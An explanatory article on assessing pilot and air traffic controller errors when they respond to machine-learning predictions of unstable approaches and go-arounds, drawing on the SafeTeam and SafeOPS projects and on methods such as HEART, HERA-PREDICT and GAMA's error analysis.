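# Human Error Assessment and Reduction for Pilots and Controllers Using Machine-Learning Predictions

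## Predictions during approach and the method for assessing human error

Human error assessment is a branch of safety engineering that studies the mistakes people can make in a task. An analyst lists the possible errors, estimates how likely each is, and looks for changes to equipment, procedures or training that would make the serious ones rarer. Engineers developed the early methods for nuclear power plants, and researchers have since applied them to air traffic control and, less often, to the cockpit. Machine learning has introduced a new task to assess, in which a pilot or controller receives a statistical warning in the last minutes of a flight and has seconds to accept or reject it.

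*Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023), from the European research project SafeTeam on digital assistants in aviation, sets out the design of a cockpit warning called the Stabilized Approach Digital Assistant (SADA). The display warns pilots that an approach is likely to become unstable, which means that the aircraft will probably be too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing when it reaches the height at which the airline wants the approach to be stable. For example, the warning might appear when an airliner on a normal glide path is four nautical miles from the runway and nearly 1,300 feet above it. The crew would then have about half a minute to respond. The pilots could correct the approach by slowing down, lowering the landing gear or extending more flap. They could continue as they are, perhaps because they disbelieve the warning or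 had already begun to slow. They could also go around, which means abandoning the landing, adding power and climbing away for another attempt.

Suppose the tower controller handling the same flight plans to release a departure just ahead of it. If the arriving crew then goes around, both aircraft will be climbing away from the same runway, close together, and the controller must separate them quickly. A model that predicts the go-around gives the controller a reason to keep the departing aircraft on the ground. If the prediction is wrong, that aircraft has waited unnecessarily. SafeOPS, an earlier European project, worked on a tool that predicts go-arounds for tower controllers, and *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) examined how the tool would change controllers' work.

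Pilots can respond to a warning by correcting the approach, which can make the prediction turn out to be wrong. Controllers don't fly the aircraft, so they can only rearrange the traffic around it.

### The stabilised approach, the gate and the go-around

In a stabilised approach, the aircraft meets the operator's limits for speed, flight path, descent rate, power and configuration by a set height, called the stabilisation gate. *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), published by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, states that a crew that does not meet these criteria at the gate must discontinue the approach and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, suggests a gate of 1,000 feet above the airport when the crew must fly by instruments and 500 feet when the weather allows them to fly by outside view. Airlines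 do not all use the same heights, and IATA regards the variation as a possible source of confusion.

Accidents are so rare that one year's total is weak evidence of a trend. IATA (2026) counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, compared with 1.42 in 2024 and an average of 1.27 over 2021–2025. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 101 accidents to commercial airliners of all types in the same year, 28% fewer than in 2024. The two totals presumably differ because the organizations use different criteria for what to count.

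IATA found that unstable approaches were a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. The accidents in those years that involved an unstable approach included 15 hard landings, 14 runway or taxiway excursions, and a few tail strikes and undershoots. Some of the causes IATA lists start outside the cockpit, such as gusty wind, a late change of runway, or a controller asking the crew to keep its speed up so that more aircraft can land.

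Crews usually do not follow the go-around rule. SafeTeam reviews a study of 79,766 recorded approaches, of which 3,115 (3.91%) were unstable, and in 97.43% of those the crew did not go around. *Unstable Approaches*, a paper on the legal and psychological side of the problem, puts the share at 95–97%. The first figure may overstate noncompliance, because the study fixed the gate at 1,000 feet for every approach, and some of those crews may have been flying in clear weather to a 500-foot gate. But this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. One possible reason for it is that nearly every pilot who has continued an unstable approach has seen it end in an ordinary landing. As a rough estimate, if 4% of 38.7 million flights end with an unstable approach, crews fly about 1.5 million of them a year, compared with 51 accidents of every kind.

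Crews rarely abandon a landing even when their own instruments show that the approach is outside the limits, so they are unlikely to abandon one because of a predicted probability. A warning before the gate can still give them time to correct the approach.

The same recordings contain 215 go-arounds (0.27% of approaches), and only 36% of them followed an unstable approach. Crews also go around when, for example, another aircraft is still on the runway or the wind shifts suddenly. Even a model that predicted instability perfectly would miss most go-arounds, which are the events that matter to the tower, so the controller's tool has to predict go-arounds directly.

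### How a model learns from recorded flights

Airliners carry a Quick Access Recorder, which stores speeds, altitudes, control positions and system states throughout the flight. Airline safety departments routinely search these recordings for moments when a value exceeded its limit. A predictive model uses the same data to identify what tends to precede those moments.

SafeTeam started from models trained in an earlier project, SafeClouds.eu. The researchers on that project labelled past approaches by fixed rules. They classed an approach as unstable at low severity if the aircraft descended faster than 1,000 feet per minute for three seconds while below 1,000 feet, and at high severity if the rate exceeded 1,200 feet per minute. Similar rules covered airspeed, flaps, landing gear, bank angle and deviation from the glide path. Software then computed some 600 values for each approach, including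 airspeed, the aircraft's energy, wind, flight duration and radio traffic. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. Since instability typically began about three nautical miles from the runway, the researchers set the prediction point at four, which gives the pilot roughly 30 seconds' warning.

The model detects patterns that accompany unstable approaches, but those patterns may not cause them. Its most influential input was the air-pressure setting at the destination airport, which ranked above the airspeed at four miles.

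In the SafeClouds.eu data, the event occurred in about 5% of all approaches, which is its *base rate*. The model had a *precision* of 0.85, meaning that 85% of its warnings were correct, and a *recall* of 0.53, meaning that it warned of 53% of the actual events.

At a base rate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 approaches become unstable. The model warns of 53% of these, or 265, and misses the other 235. If those 265 correct warnings make up 85% of all warnings, the model gives about 312 warnings in total, of which 47 are false. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of the model, because a program that never gave a warning would be right for 95% of approaches.

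If an airline used the same model on routes where only 1% of approaches become unstable, it would still catch 53% of them and give false warnings on about 0.5% of stable approaches (47 in 9,500). In 10,000 approaches, it would give 53 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Precision would fall from 85% to 52%, even though the model had not changed. At 0.27%, the rate of go-arounds in the recordings above, precision would be below 25%. Any tool for controllers has to overcome this problem, because go-arounds are so rare.

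The effect can also make a published result look better than it would be in practice. A second SafeClouds.eu model, a neural network that processes the flight as a continuous series, reached a recall of 0.98 with a precision of 0.77, which looks far better. However, these figures are consistent only if around 17% of its test cases were unstable. At a base rate of 5%, the same performance would give a precision slightly under one half. The crew would get a warning before almost every unstable approach, but slightly more than half of all warnings would be false.

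In the study of 79,766 approaches, researchers compared twelve models. The best one performed worse as they moved the prediction from 5 to 40 seconds before the gate, so a designer who wants to give the crew longer to respond has to accept a less reliable warning.

### Deterministic alerts and statistical predictions

Controllers already work with automatic alerts, such as the conflict alert, which projects the tracks of two aircraft from their current positions and speeds and sounds if the tracks come too close. Humm and Abate describe this as a deterministic model, which calculates what will happen if neither aircraft changes course or speed. A faulty sensor can make the result wrong, and a pilot may turn a moment later and make the alert unnecessary. But the controller can see what triggered the alert by looking at the two aircraft on the radar screen.

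The SafeOPS tool estimates how likely an arriving aircraft is to go around by comparing its type, speed, descent rate and approach angle, along with the weather, with records of earlier flights into that airport. Even when the instruments and software work as designed, an aircraft that is predicted to go around may land. If the model gives each of 100 arrivals an 80% probability of going around and 20 of them land, the 80% figure was accurate, but the controller could not have known beforehand which 20 would land.

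Humm and Abate see two difficulties in giving probabilistic predictions to people who have spent their careers working with deterministic information. The controller has to decide whether a prediction is certain enough to act on, a judgement that a conflict alert does not require. It is also unclear how a controller with only a few seconds should interpret 80% on a display, compared with 85% or 99%.

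Experience is also a poor guide to whether a warning was correct, because a crew that heeds it may slow down and pass the gate within limits. The recorder then shows a stable approach, and anyone who scores the warning afterwards will count it as false. SafeTeam suggests that the neural network's test data already had this problem, since pilots may have corrected some approaches in the seconds after the prediction point. A conflict alert has less of this problem because everyone understands it to mean that a conflict will occur unless somebody acts.

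An analyst cannot tell from the outcome of a flight whether someone made a mistake. A pilot who dismisses a false warning may have had the same information, and reasoned in the same way, as a pilot who dismisses a correct one. The analyst therefore has to define the error by what the person should have done with the information available, and then estimate how often people fail to do it.

### HEART, and a different method with the name HEAR

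The established technique for that estimate is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams introduced in the 1980s. The analyst matches the task to one of several broad types, each with a starting error probability, and raises that probability for every condition that makes error more likely, such as shortage of time. The result is a human error probability, the expected share of attempts in which a person makes the specified error. Comparing the sizes of the adjustments shows which condition to tackle first.

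HEART applies numbers to an older idea, that the conditions of a task drive the error rate and can be changed. Humm and Abate describe a case from the Second World War in which highly trained B-17 pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to retract the flaps. The two switches were identical and sat side by side. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the error almost disappeared.

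Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, place HEART in the first generation of human reliability methods, which began with a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. They object that these methods treat the operator much like a mechanical or electrical part and barely address how person and system interact, a serious objection when the task is to respond to a model's output. They also note that little work of this kind has been done in aviation. The nearest precedent is the Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA), which the European air navigation organisation Eurocontrol introduced in 2007 as an adaptation of HEART to air traffic management. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) adds that HEART and similar techniques depend on the experience of the team using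 them and handle several simultaneous risks poorly. A busy approach in bad weather involves several such risks.

HEAR (Human Error *Analysis* and Reduction) is a separate method from HEART and comes from the Korean railways. *A Methodology for Analyzing Human Error in Railway Operations* (2009) introduced it for accident investigators who had no systematic way of finding the roots of an error. Kim, Baek and Yoon (2010) turned it into software in *Development and evaluation of a computer-aided system for analyzing human error*, and Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) were still using it in *Human Error Incident Study of Korean High-Speed Train Drivers*. An investigator starts with a past accident or incident and establishes the sequence of wrong actions. The investigator then works back from the direct errors to the person and the task, and then to the organisation's rules, training, management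 and culture, and makes recommendations based on the causes at each level.

*An Integrated Framework for Implementing Safety-I and Safety-II Principles in Aviation Safety* (2025) applies HEAR to three kinds of aviation event, including an approach that the crew aborted because the aircraft was too high and too fast. The problem began early, when the pilot slowed down without considering the flow of traffic. Altitude restrictions and separation instructions then left the aircraft with too much energy. Across the three analyses, 47 of 54 contributing factors (87%) were organisational, with training the largest group. This percentage is weak evidence because the researchers chose the cases for convenience and reconstructed the aborted approach from operational experience. Still, the case suggests that assessing only the last half-minute can miss earlier causes.

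HEAR explains an event after it has happened and gives no probability. HEART assesses a task in advance, even one that nobody has yet performed in service, so it suits a warning system still in development. The phrase "human error assessment and reduction" is also HEART's name without the final word, so it is sensible to read it as referring to HEART.

Neither SafeOPS nor SafeTeam appears to have published a HEART calculation. In eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022, the SafeOPS researchers reviewed the proposed display with its users and checked it against design requirements and rules of thumb. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) sets out the project's own procedure for teams with little or no human-factors expertise. These teams use hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into tasks and subtasks, to examine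 the existing work, its division between people and the assistant, and the risks of the proposed design. Both projects looked for possible human errors but did not estimate how often they would occur. Any error probability for either assistant is, for now, an analyst's illustration based on starting values from other tasks.

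## Mapping the task and finding the possible errors

An error probability must be estimated for a specific error, such as "the pilot reads the warning but doesn't change the speed". Before estimating probabilities for a cockpit or tower assistant, an analyst therefore writes down what people do now and what they will do once the display shows the prediction, then looks for possible mistakes in the steps that differ.

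SafeTeam divides this work into three phases: modelling the present system, allocating tasks between people and the assistant, and assessing the risks of the new arrangement. The procedure is deliberately simple and is meant to achieve 80% of the result with 20% of the effort. It mainly covers how people think and cooperate, so a team still needs other methods for technical and organisational safety.

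### The approach as crews fly it now

In the first phase, the team interviews or observes the people who do the job and draws their work as a tree. The goal at the top, a safe landing from a stable approach, branches into tasks and then into subtasks. Under SafeTeam's rules, any task that is split must have at least two subtasks, and the tree goes no deeper than four or five levels. Colours mark who does each step. Short notes called plans record whether steps happen in sequence, at the same time or only under some condition.

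The team also labels each step at the bottom of the tree as one of four types: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying out an action. If a step needs two labels, the team may have to split it.

SafeTeam built the tree for the cockpit assistant from workshops with pilots and other airline staff. The pilot flying controls speed, track and descent, with or without the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the same values and calls out deviations. Between them, the pilots also configure the aircraft, talk to the tower and the cabin, and complete briefings and checklists.

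On a typical approach, the crew starts extending the flaps 12 to 15 nautical miles from the runway, at 200 to 220 knots. The aircraft joins the glide path between 11 and 6 miles out. The crew lowers the landing gear at about 6 miles and selects the final flap setting at about 4, a mile before the stabilisation gate at 1,000 feet.

The SafeClouds.eu models make their prediction at four miles, so the warning would arrive just as the crew was setting the final flap, when both pilots are busy. They also have a reasonable excuse for ignoring a speed warning, because the flap they have just selected will slow the aircraft. The workload is higher still on approaches without vertical guidance, where the pilots have to check their height against the distance to the runway themselves.

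### The approach with a prediction added

In the second phase, the team copies the tree and edits it to include the assistant, recolouring the steps that the software takes over and adding boxes for new steps. The team then does the tabular task analysis. It moves the bottom-level steps involved in the change into a table, marks each one as new, affected or reassigned, and lists the other steps that depend on it.

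The list of dependencies is there because replacing one human step with software usually changes other steps too. Researchers call the opposite belief the "substitution myth". SafeTeam suggests asking what a person will base a decision on once software does the analysis that used to come before it. A pilot who compares the falling speed with the remaining distance learns to judge whether the aircraft will be ready at the gate. If the assistant makes that judgement on every flight, the pilot may lose some of this skill, even if the predictions are good.

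In SafeTeam's table for the cockpit assistant, gathering the data and predicting an unstable approach are new steps. Six existing steps change: monitoring speed, monitoring track, monitoring vertical path, announcing the plan to the other pilot, announcing deviations, and thinking ahead.

The table has two gaps. Its entry for the prediction lists controlling and configuring the aircraft among the tasks affected, but the rows for those tasks have no mark and no risks, although a crew would use exactly these steps to correct the approach. There is also no row for the decision to accept or reject the warning. An analyst could fill both gaps with an extra branch for responding to a prediction:

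1. Notice the warning (acquiring information).
2. Find the value that triggered it and compare it with the instruments (analysing).
3. Choose whether to correct the approach, continue or go around (deciding).
4. Slow down, extend flap or gear, or start the climb (acting).
5. Check at the gate whether the aircraft is within limits, and go around if it is not (analysing, deciding and acting).

Under the plan for this branch, the crew would do steps 1 to 4 in order when a warning appears, and step 5 on every approach. Step 5 must not depend on the warning, because the gate check also protects the crew when the model misses an unstable approach.

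The controller's branch also starts with noticing the prediction. The controller then compares the arrival's distance with the time a departing aircraft needs to get clear, decides whether to hold or release the departure, and gives the instruction. But the controller also has to watch the arrival until it lands or climbs away and then release the waiting aircraft, so a plan to hold a departure can fail after the controller has made the right decision.

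### Asking what could go wrong

In the third phase, the team adds two columns to the table, one for risks and one for design changes that might reduce them. SafeTeam supplies questions for each type of step. When a step involves acquiring information, the team asks when the data could be incomplete, outdated or late. For analysis, the team asks what could lead to a misinterpretation. For decisions, it asks how the assistant conveys its uncertainty and what happens if the person disagrees with it. For actions, it asks what a delay would cause and whether anyone could recover from a mistake.

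The cockpit risks SafeTeam recorded are fairly general. Limits that are too strict could cause nuisance alerts and unnecessary go-arounds, and the pilots could misunderstand each other. A false prediction could lead to a needless go-around, which has risks of its own, while a missed event could make a risky approach seem safe. The suggested remedies are training, standard wording and suitable alert limits. The worked example gives no remedy for false predictions, the most direct risk of the new system, and lists only "To be decided".

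Complacency appears in all six changed rows of the cockpit table. SafeTeam advises teams to look for a cause shared by several risks and, if they find one, to consider dividing the work differently. By that advice, the designers should at least have reconsidered whether the pilot monitoring and the assistant ought to watch the same values at the same time. The table proposes training and, in some rows, better alert limits.

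### Errors that pilots could make

"Complacency" is too broad to test or to assign a probability. An analyst can identify specific errors by pairing each model outcome with each crew response. The model can give a correct warning, give a false warning, correctly give no warning, or miss an approach that becomes unstable. The crew can accept the output, reject it, respond too late or misunderstand it. When the model gives no warning, accepting the output means carrying on as normal, and rejecting it means acting as though something were wrong.

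The analyst also needs a rule for judging the crew's response. Suppose the airline requires the crew to check speed, flight path and configuration after every warning, correct anything that needs it, and apply the gate limits on every approach. Under this rule, a crew that checks after a false warning and then continues has made no error, but a crew that ignores the warning without checking has made one, even if the landing is normal.

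The entries below come from reasoning through the steps of the task under this assumed rule, not from observing crews. They leave out correct responses, such as a pilot noticing excess speed when the model has missed it.

| Prediction | Response | Cue | Likely cause | Consequence | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right warning | Reject | Caution appears while the speed is already falling | Crew expects to be within limits by the gate, or remembers false warnings | Aircraft reaches the gate unstable | Good if the crew applies the gate rule, poor if it continues as most crews do |
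| Right warning | Too late | Caution appears during the final flap setting | Both pilots are busy | Too little distance remains to slow down | Go-around only |
| Right warning | Misunderstood: wrong value | General "unstable" message | Crew assumes that speed is the problem when it is the descent rate | Correction leaves the real deviation in place or makes it worse | Fair if the pilot monitoring reads out the values |
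| Right warning | Misunderstood: probability read as certainty | High percentage or urgent colour | Crew believes that no correction can work | Go-around from an approach that the crew could have corrected | None once the climb begins, though the crew can land on the next attempt |
| False warning | Accept without checking | Caution appears but the instruments look normal | Crew trusts the assistant over the instruments | Needless go-around, or a correction that makes the aircraft too slow | Good if either pilot checks the speed in time |
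| False warning | Reject without checking | Caution appears | Habit of dismissing warnings | No harm on this flight, but the habit grows stronger | Poor, because nothing reveals the error |
| False warning | Too late | Crew notices the caution close to the gate | Attention was elsewhere | Hurried change of power or flap upsets a stable approach | Fair, through the gate check |
| Right silence | Reject | No message when the crew expected one | Crew suspects a fault in the assistant | Crew attends to the assistant instead of the approach | Good if the crew can easily see the system's status |
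| Right silence | Misunderstood: silence read as a guarantee | No message | Many uneventful approaches without a warning | No harm on this flight, but the crew monitors less | Poor, because nothing reveals the error |
| Missed event | Accept without monitoring | No message | Crew takes silence as evidence that all is well | Deviation goes unnoticed until the gate | Fair, through the gate check or a separate landing monitor |
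| Missed event | Too late | Speed looks high but there is no message | Pilot monitoring waits for the assistant to confirm the doubt | Callout and correction come late | Fair, and worse with every second of delay |
| Missed event | Misunderstood: assistant is inactive | No message because the assistant is off or cannot assess the approach | A blank display looks the same as a favourable prediction | Crew believes that the model has checked the approach | Good if the display shows that the assistant is inactive |

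Some aircraft already have the separate landing monitor. Honeywell's SmartLanding, which SafeTeam reviews, alerts the crew if the aircraft is too high, too fast or wrongly configured between 950 and 450 feet above the runway. If the problem continues below 450 feet, the system announces that the approach is unstable. A crew that received no prediction could still get these alerts, but only after passing a 1,000-foot gate, when a go-around is the proper response.

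Pilots in the SafeTeam workshops asked for a display without percentages, to avoid complicated interpretation, although their list of wishes also includes showing the probability on the main flight display. Even without the number, a crew could still take a prediction as certain. All five respondents to a questionnaire chose the highest alert level, normally red, both for an unstable approach that the system had detected and for a severe one that it predicted as very likely, so the same colour would mark both actual and possible events. Users also wanted most predictions to look less prominent than detections, which would reduce the problem in milder cases.

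The absence of a message is also ambiguous. It can mean that the model predicts a stable approach, or that the approach is outside the conditions the model can handle and the prediction mode is therefore inactive. The crew may also have switched the assistant off or muted it, which several pilots wanted to be able to do if false alerts became a distraction.

### Errors that controllers could make

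*A Method for Predicting Human Error in ATM (HERA-PREDICT)* (Isaac, Straeter and Van Damme, 2004) presents an older method for controllers in air traffic management (ATM). It adapts Eurocontrol's system for classifying past air traffic control incidents so that analysts can use it to anticipate errors. The paper tries the method on the move from paper to electronic flight strips, the records on which controllers track each aircraft.

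HERA-PREDICT has nine steps and, like SafeTeam's procedure, compares the present task with the changed one. The analyst describes each version, checks the description with working controllers, and records the conditions around every task, such as a poor handover or too much trust in a colleague. The analyst then lists the differences in a "change matrix", identifies the possible errors and their mechanisms for each changed task, and judges the risk from how often the task occurs and how severe the result could be.

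The search for possible errors starts from a collision, the outcome controllers most need to prevent, and works backwards. For the tower, an analyst could ask how a departing aircraft and one going around could end up climbing close together even though the model had predicted the go-around. Going by the method's list of mechanisms, the controller might see the prediction late, attach it to the wrong aircraft, deny the risk or take too long to decide.

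The controller might also accept the prediction, plan to hold the departure and then forget the plan. The categories of accepting, rejecting, responding late and misunderstanding don't cover this error, because the controller understood the prediction and made the right decision in time. Isaac and colleagues note that people lose information from working memory, or confuse it with other information, unless they process it within about a minute. An arrival four miles out at 140 knots would take about 100 seconds to reach the runway, so a controller who received the prediction at that point could forget the plan before the aircraft landed.

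To identify the controller's possible errors, suppose the controller must hold a departure after a warning unless the two aircraft would stay safely apart even if the arrival went around. Holding an aircraft because of a false warning delays it but breaks no rule, so it is not listed as an error. These entries, too, come from reasoning about the task and not from observation.

| Prediction | Response | Cue | Likely cause | Consequence | Chance of recovery |
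|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right warning | Reject | Warning for an arrival while a departure is waiting | Pressure to use the gap, or memory of false warnings | Two aircraft climb from the same runway close together | Controller has seconds to turn one of them or limit its climb |
| Right warning | Too late | Warning appears during a radio exchange | Late detection or late decision | Departure is already accelerating for take-off | Poor for stopping the take-off, better for separating the aircraft afterwards |
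| Right warning | Accept, then forget | A call interrupts the controller | Plan to hold the departure fades from memory | Controller releases the departure after all | Fair if a colleague or a visible reminder prompts the controller |
| Right warning | Misunderstood: wrong aircraft | Two arrivals appear close together on the display | Misidentification | Controller protects the wrong arrival | Poor until the crew reports the go-around |
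| False warning | Misunderstood: probability read as certainty | High percentage | Controller treats the go-around as settled | Controller lets another aircraft onto the runway and the arrival continues to land | Controller must order a late go-around |
| False warning | Reject without checking | Warning appears | Habit of dismissing warnings | No harm this time, but the habit grows stronger | Poor, because nothing reveals the error |
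| False warning | Too late | Controller notices the warning after clearing the departure | Late detection followed by haste | Departing crew brakes hard for no reason | Depends on the aircraft's speed |
| Right silence | Reject | No warning | Distrust after an earlier missed event | Wider gaps than necessary, and delay | Good |
| Right silence | Misunderstood: silence read as a guarantee | No warning and a tight gap | Many landings without a warning | No harm this time, but the controller begins to accept smaller gaps | Poor, because nothing reveals the error |
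| Missed event | Accept without monitoring | No warning and a tight gap | Controller takes silence as evidence that the arrival will land | Go-around with a departure close ahead | Controller has seconds after the crew's radio call |
| Missed event | Too late | Arrival looks fast or high but there is no warning | Controller waits for the tool to confirm the doubt | Departure leaves before the controller acts | Poor for preventing the conflict |
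| Missed event | Misunderstood: no prediction available | Display is blank because data are missing | Blank display looks the same as a low risk | Controller believes that the model has assessed the arrival | Good if the display marks missing data |

Treating a false warning as certain is the worst of these errors, because it can create a conflict that wouldn't have existed without the tool. Even at a predicted 80%, one aircraft in five will land, and the controller has to keep the runway available for it. A prediction can therefore justify holding a departure, but not giving the runway to someone else.

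Pilots must check the approach at a fixed point, whatever the assistant has shown them. The branch for controllers has no such check, so a controller who treats the lack of an alert as a guarantee may discover the mistake only when the crew announces a go-around.

### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

Several errors in both tables develop over weeks of using the system. Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, acting on a warning, from *reliance*, assuming all is well when there is no warning. False warnings should mainly weaken compliance, since people learn that responding is often pointless. When the system misses events, people learn to keep checking for themselves, which should mainly weaken reliance.

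*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a system's output in place of one's own checks. It can lead a pilot to act on a false warning even though the instruments look normal, or to overlook excess speed because no warning has appeared. According to SafeTeam, an operator who trusts the system too little may disregard it, and one who trusts it too much may stop monitoring. The same pilot can dismiss the warnings and still relax when there are none, so a single level of trust is too simple a description.

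The SafeClouds.eu model gives 47 false warnings and misses 235 unstable approaches per 10,000 approaches, so a pilot would see a false warning about once in 213 approaches. About one in 41 of the 9,688 approaches without a warning would become unstable, a risk of 2.4% compared with 5% for all approaches. The absence of a warning is therefore useful information, but far from a guarantee of a stable approach. For this model, too much reliance seems a bigger danger than irritation with false warnings.

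That conclusion may not hold once crews start to respond, because a warning that leads to a correction looks false afterwards. If crews corrected half of the approaches that the model rightly warned about, only 42% of its warnings would appear right, instead of 85%.

Conditions in the tower encourage controllers both to dismiss warnings and to rely too much on the absence of one. Because go-arounds are so rare, more than three-quarters of the warnings from a similar model would be false, which gives controllers a reason to ignore them. Fewer than one in 700 arrivals without a warning would result in a go-around, so a controller could go a long time assuming that no warning means no go-around before anything went wrong.

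An experiment can separate the effects of false warnings and misses by exposing different groups of pilots to each. For example, three groups could each fly 100 simulated approaches, 20 of them unstable. The first group would have no assistant. The second would have an assistant that warned of all 20 unstable approaches but also gave 10 false warnings. The third would have an assistant that gave no false warnings but missed 10 of the unstable approaches, so both assistants would make the same number of mistakes. The researchers would measure compliance by how often and how quickly pilots acted on correct warnings, and reliance by how long they took to notice a deviation when there was no warning.

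If false warnings reduced only compliance, the second group would respond poorly to warnings but would still relax when there was no warning. If those pilots also checked their instruments more often during the periods without warnings, the false warnings would have reduced their confidence in the whole system. A questionnaire about overall trust might not distinguish between these two effects. The design's drawback is that the pilots would soon expect trouble, because a fifth of the approaches are unstable. At a realistic rate of 5%, each group would have to fly 400 approaches to encounter the same 20 unstable ones.

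Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) tested the cockpit assistant with several airline pilots in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Such a trial can reveal messages that pilots misunderstand, but it is much less suited to showing how a pilot behaves after months of getting a false warning once in 200 approaches.

The choice of warning threshold also affects these habits. In SafeTeam's workshops, airlines wanted to minimize missed events, while pilots wanted to minimize false warnings. One proposal was to let users adjust the threshold to their own view of risk. This would settle the disagreement, but for pilots who changed crews or aircraft, the absence of a warning could mean a different level of risk from one flight to the next.

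### Judging how serious an error is

The tables don't show which errors a designer must prevent. To identify them, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body for aircraft makers, developed a method from its review of recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) recommends a team with knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety. For each error, the team describes the effect on the aircraft, its occupants and the crew, and rates the severity on the scale engineers use for equipment failures. The team then identifies mitigations and rates the error again.

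GAMA recommends accepting an error made in normal conditions only if its severity with mitigations is "Major" or less, a level that still allows continued safe flight and landing. It sets no such limit for errors a crew makes while responding to a failure, because the failure may already be more severe than "Major".

If a pilot receives no warning, stops monitoring and reaches the gate too fast, the go-around rule is meant to limit the consequences. Crews seldom follow that rule, so the rating depends heavily on how much credit the team gives the rule. The certification requirement behind the method concerns what the equipment itself provides for managing errors. A landing monitor fits that description more clearly than a rule in the airline's manual.

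GAMA limits the analysis to errors that qualified, trained crews can reasonably be expected to make in service, such as acting too late, making too small a change, using a similar neighbouring control or misreading information. It excludes malicious acts, lapses of manual flying skill and reckless decisions that show a substantial disregard for safety. Continuing an unstable approach is hard to exclude as reckless, because nearly every crew does it. GAMA also allows a skipped procedure to count as an error if the interface design contributed to it, which would cover a crew that mistook a blank display for a favourable prediction.

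GAMA gives two reasons for predicting errors as well as watching for them in trials. A rare error may not occur during a test, and an attempt to provoke it may alert the pilots to what the researchers want to see. If an error doesn't appear in service records, that doesn't prove it can't happen, since the crew may not have reported it.

HERA-PREDICT, which draws on incident reports, is better for explaining how an error could arise, especially in a team. Isaac and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant loss of predictive power with a set of 55 events compared with a set of 165. GAMA's method is better for deciding whether a design is acceptable, but GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, so analysts could miss a late warning that coincides with a misunderstanding between the pilots.

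The two methods also treat frequency differently. HERA-PREDICT uses both how often a task occurs and how severe an error would be. GAMA considers likelihood only for certain errors that mitigations cannot reduce to "Major", and tells applicants to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error. Anyone who wants to use HEART in certification would have to answer that objection.

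### Whether "error" is the right unit

Some safety researchers object to error tables altogether. According to SafeTeam, investigators attribute 60 to 90% of major accidents and incidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to human error, but the same action can lead to success on one day and an accident on another. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel prefers to study *performance variability*, the adjustments people constantly make to fit their conditions. Most of these adjustments work, and people also use them to rescue situations that nobody planned for.

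Unstable approaches strongly support this objection. A pilot who keeps the speed up at the controller's request helps traffic flow and usually still lands normally. With a stronger tailwind, the same decision leaves the aircraft too fast at the stabilization gate. Calling the decision an error only when the tailwind is stronger does little to explain what happened.

Hollnagel's alternative, the functional resonance analysis method, describes work as a set of linked functions. The analyst records each function's inputs and outputs, what must be in place before it can start, the resources it uses, what controls it and how much time it has. The analyst then asks how the output normally varies and whether several ordinary variations could combine to cause a problem.

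In the aborted approach from the 2025 study of Safety-I and Safety-II, the pilot slowed early. An error table could include that choice, but its effect depended on altitude restrictions and separation instructions that came later. A tailwind, a request to keep the speed up and a slightly late flap selection could together lead to a warning from an onboard assistant just when both pilots were busy. Each of these events is ordinary, and no row in the pilot table contains the whole sequence.

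The objection is stronger as a criticism of how investigators explain accidents than as a reason not to list errors during design. An engineer deciding how the display should look when the assistant is inactive needs to know that a pilot could mistake a blank screen for a favourable prediction, and a general account of variability may not include that detail. The two views are also compatible. Isaac and colleagues attribute performance failures to unanticipated variability in the whole air traffic system but still classify errors, and GAMA states that a flight-crew error is not a failure of the crew.

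An analyst can take account of the criticism by asking which normal conditions would make the mistaken response in each row seem sensible. The answer can become a test case, such as a correct speed warning that appears two seconds after the crew has selected more flap. The analyst can also estimate probabilities for the specific errors in the rows.

It also helps to read the pilot and controller tables together, because a go-around is often the pilots' last chance of recovery but the start of the hazard for the controller. One of the airlines' aims for the cockpit assistant is for crews to go around more often when an approach is unstable at the gate. If it achieves this without preventing at least as many unstable approaches, the tower will handle more go-arounds, and a prediction model trained on earlier flights may not predict them.

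## Estimating how likely each error is

The pilot and controller tables list mistakes but do not show how likely each one is. HEART estimates a mistake's probability by adjusting a starting probability for the conditions of the task. The analyst then identifies the conditions that a designer or an airline could improve, and repeats the calculation to see how much the improvements would reduce the probability.

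Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, investigated 35 methods for Britain's Health and Safety Executive and judged 17 of them, including HEART, potentially useful in hazardous industries. They describe HEART as quick to apply and easy for engineers to understand. One person can carry out an assessment, although Bell and Holroyd expect that person to talk to the people who do the job. In aviation, *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* uses HEART to study the conditions that harm performance in flight and to look for remedies.

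### The task type and its starting value

HEART has eight task types, labelled A to H, and a ninth, M, for tasks that fit none of the others. They range from a totally unfamiliar task done at speed to a completely familiar one that comes up several times an hour. The starting value is the error probability to expect when nothing about the conditions makes the task harder. An analyst assessing the response to a prediction might consider these types:

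| Type | Task | Starting value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Routine, highly practised, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 | The crew sees a caution and makes a small, familiar correction |
| F | Putting a system into a new or earlier state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | The airline has a written response to the warning, and the pilot monitoring checks it |
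| H | Responding correctly to a system's command when automated supervision interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | The software monitors the approach and prompts the crew |

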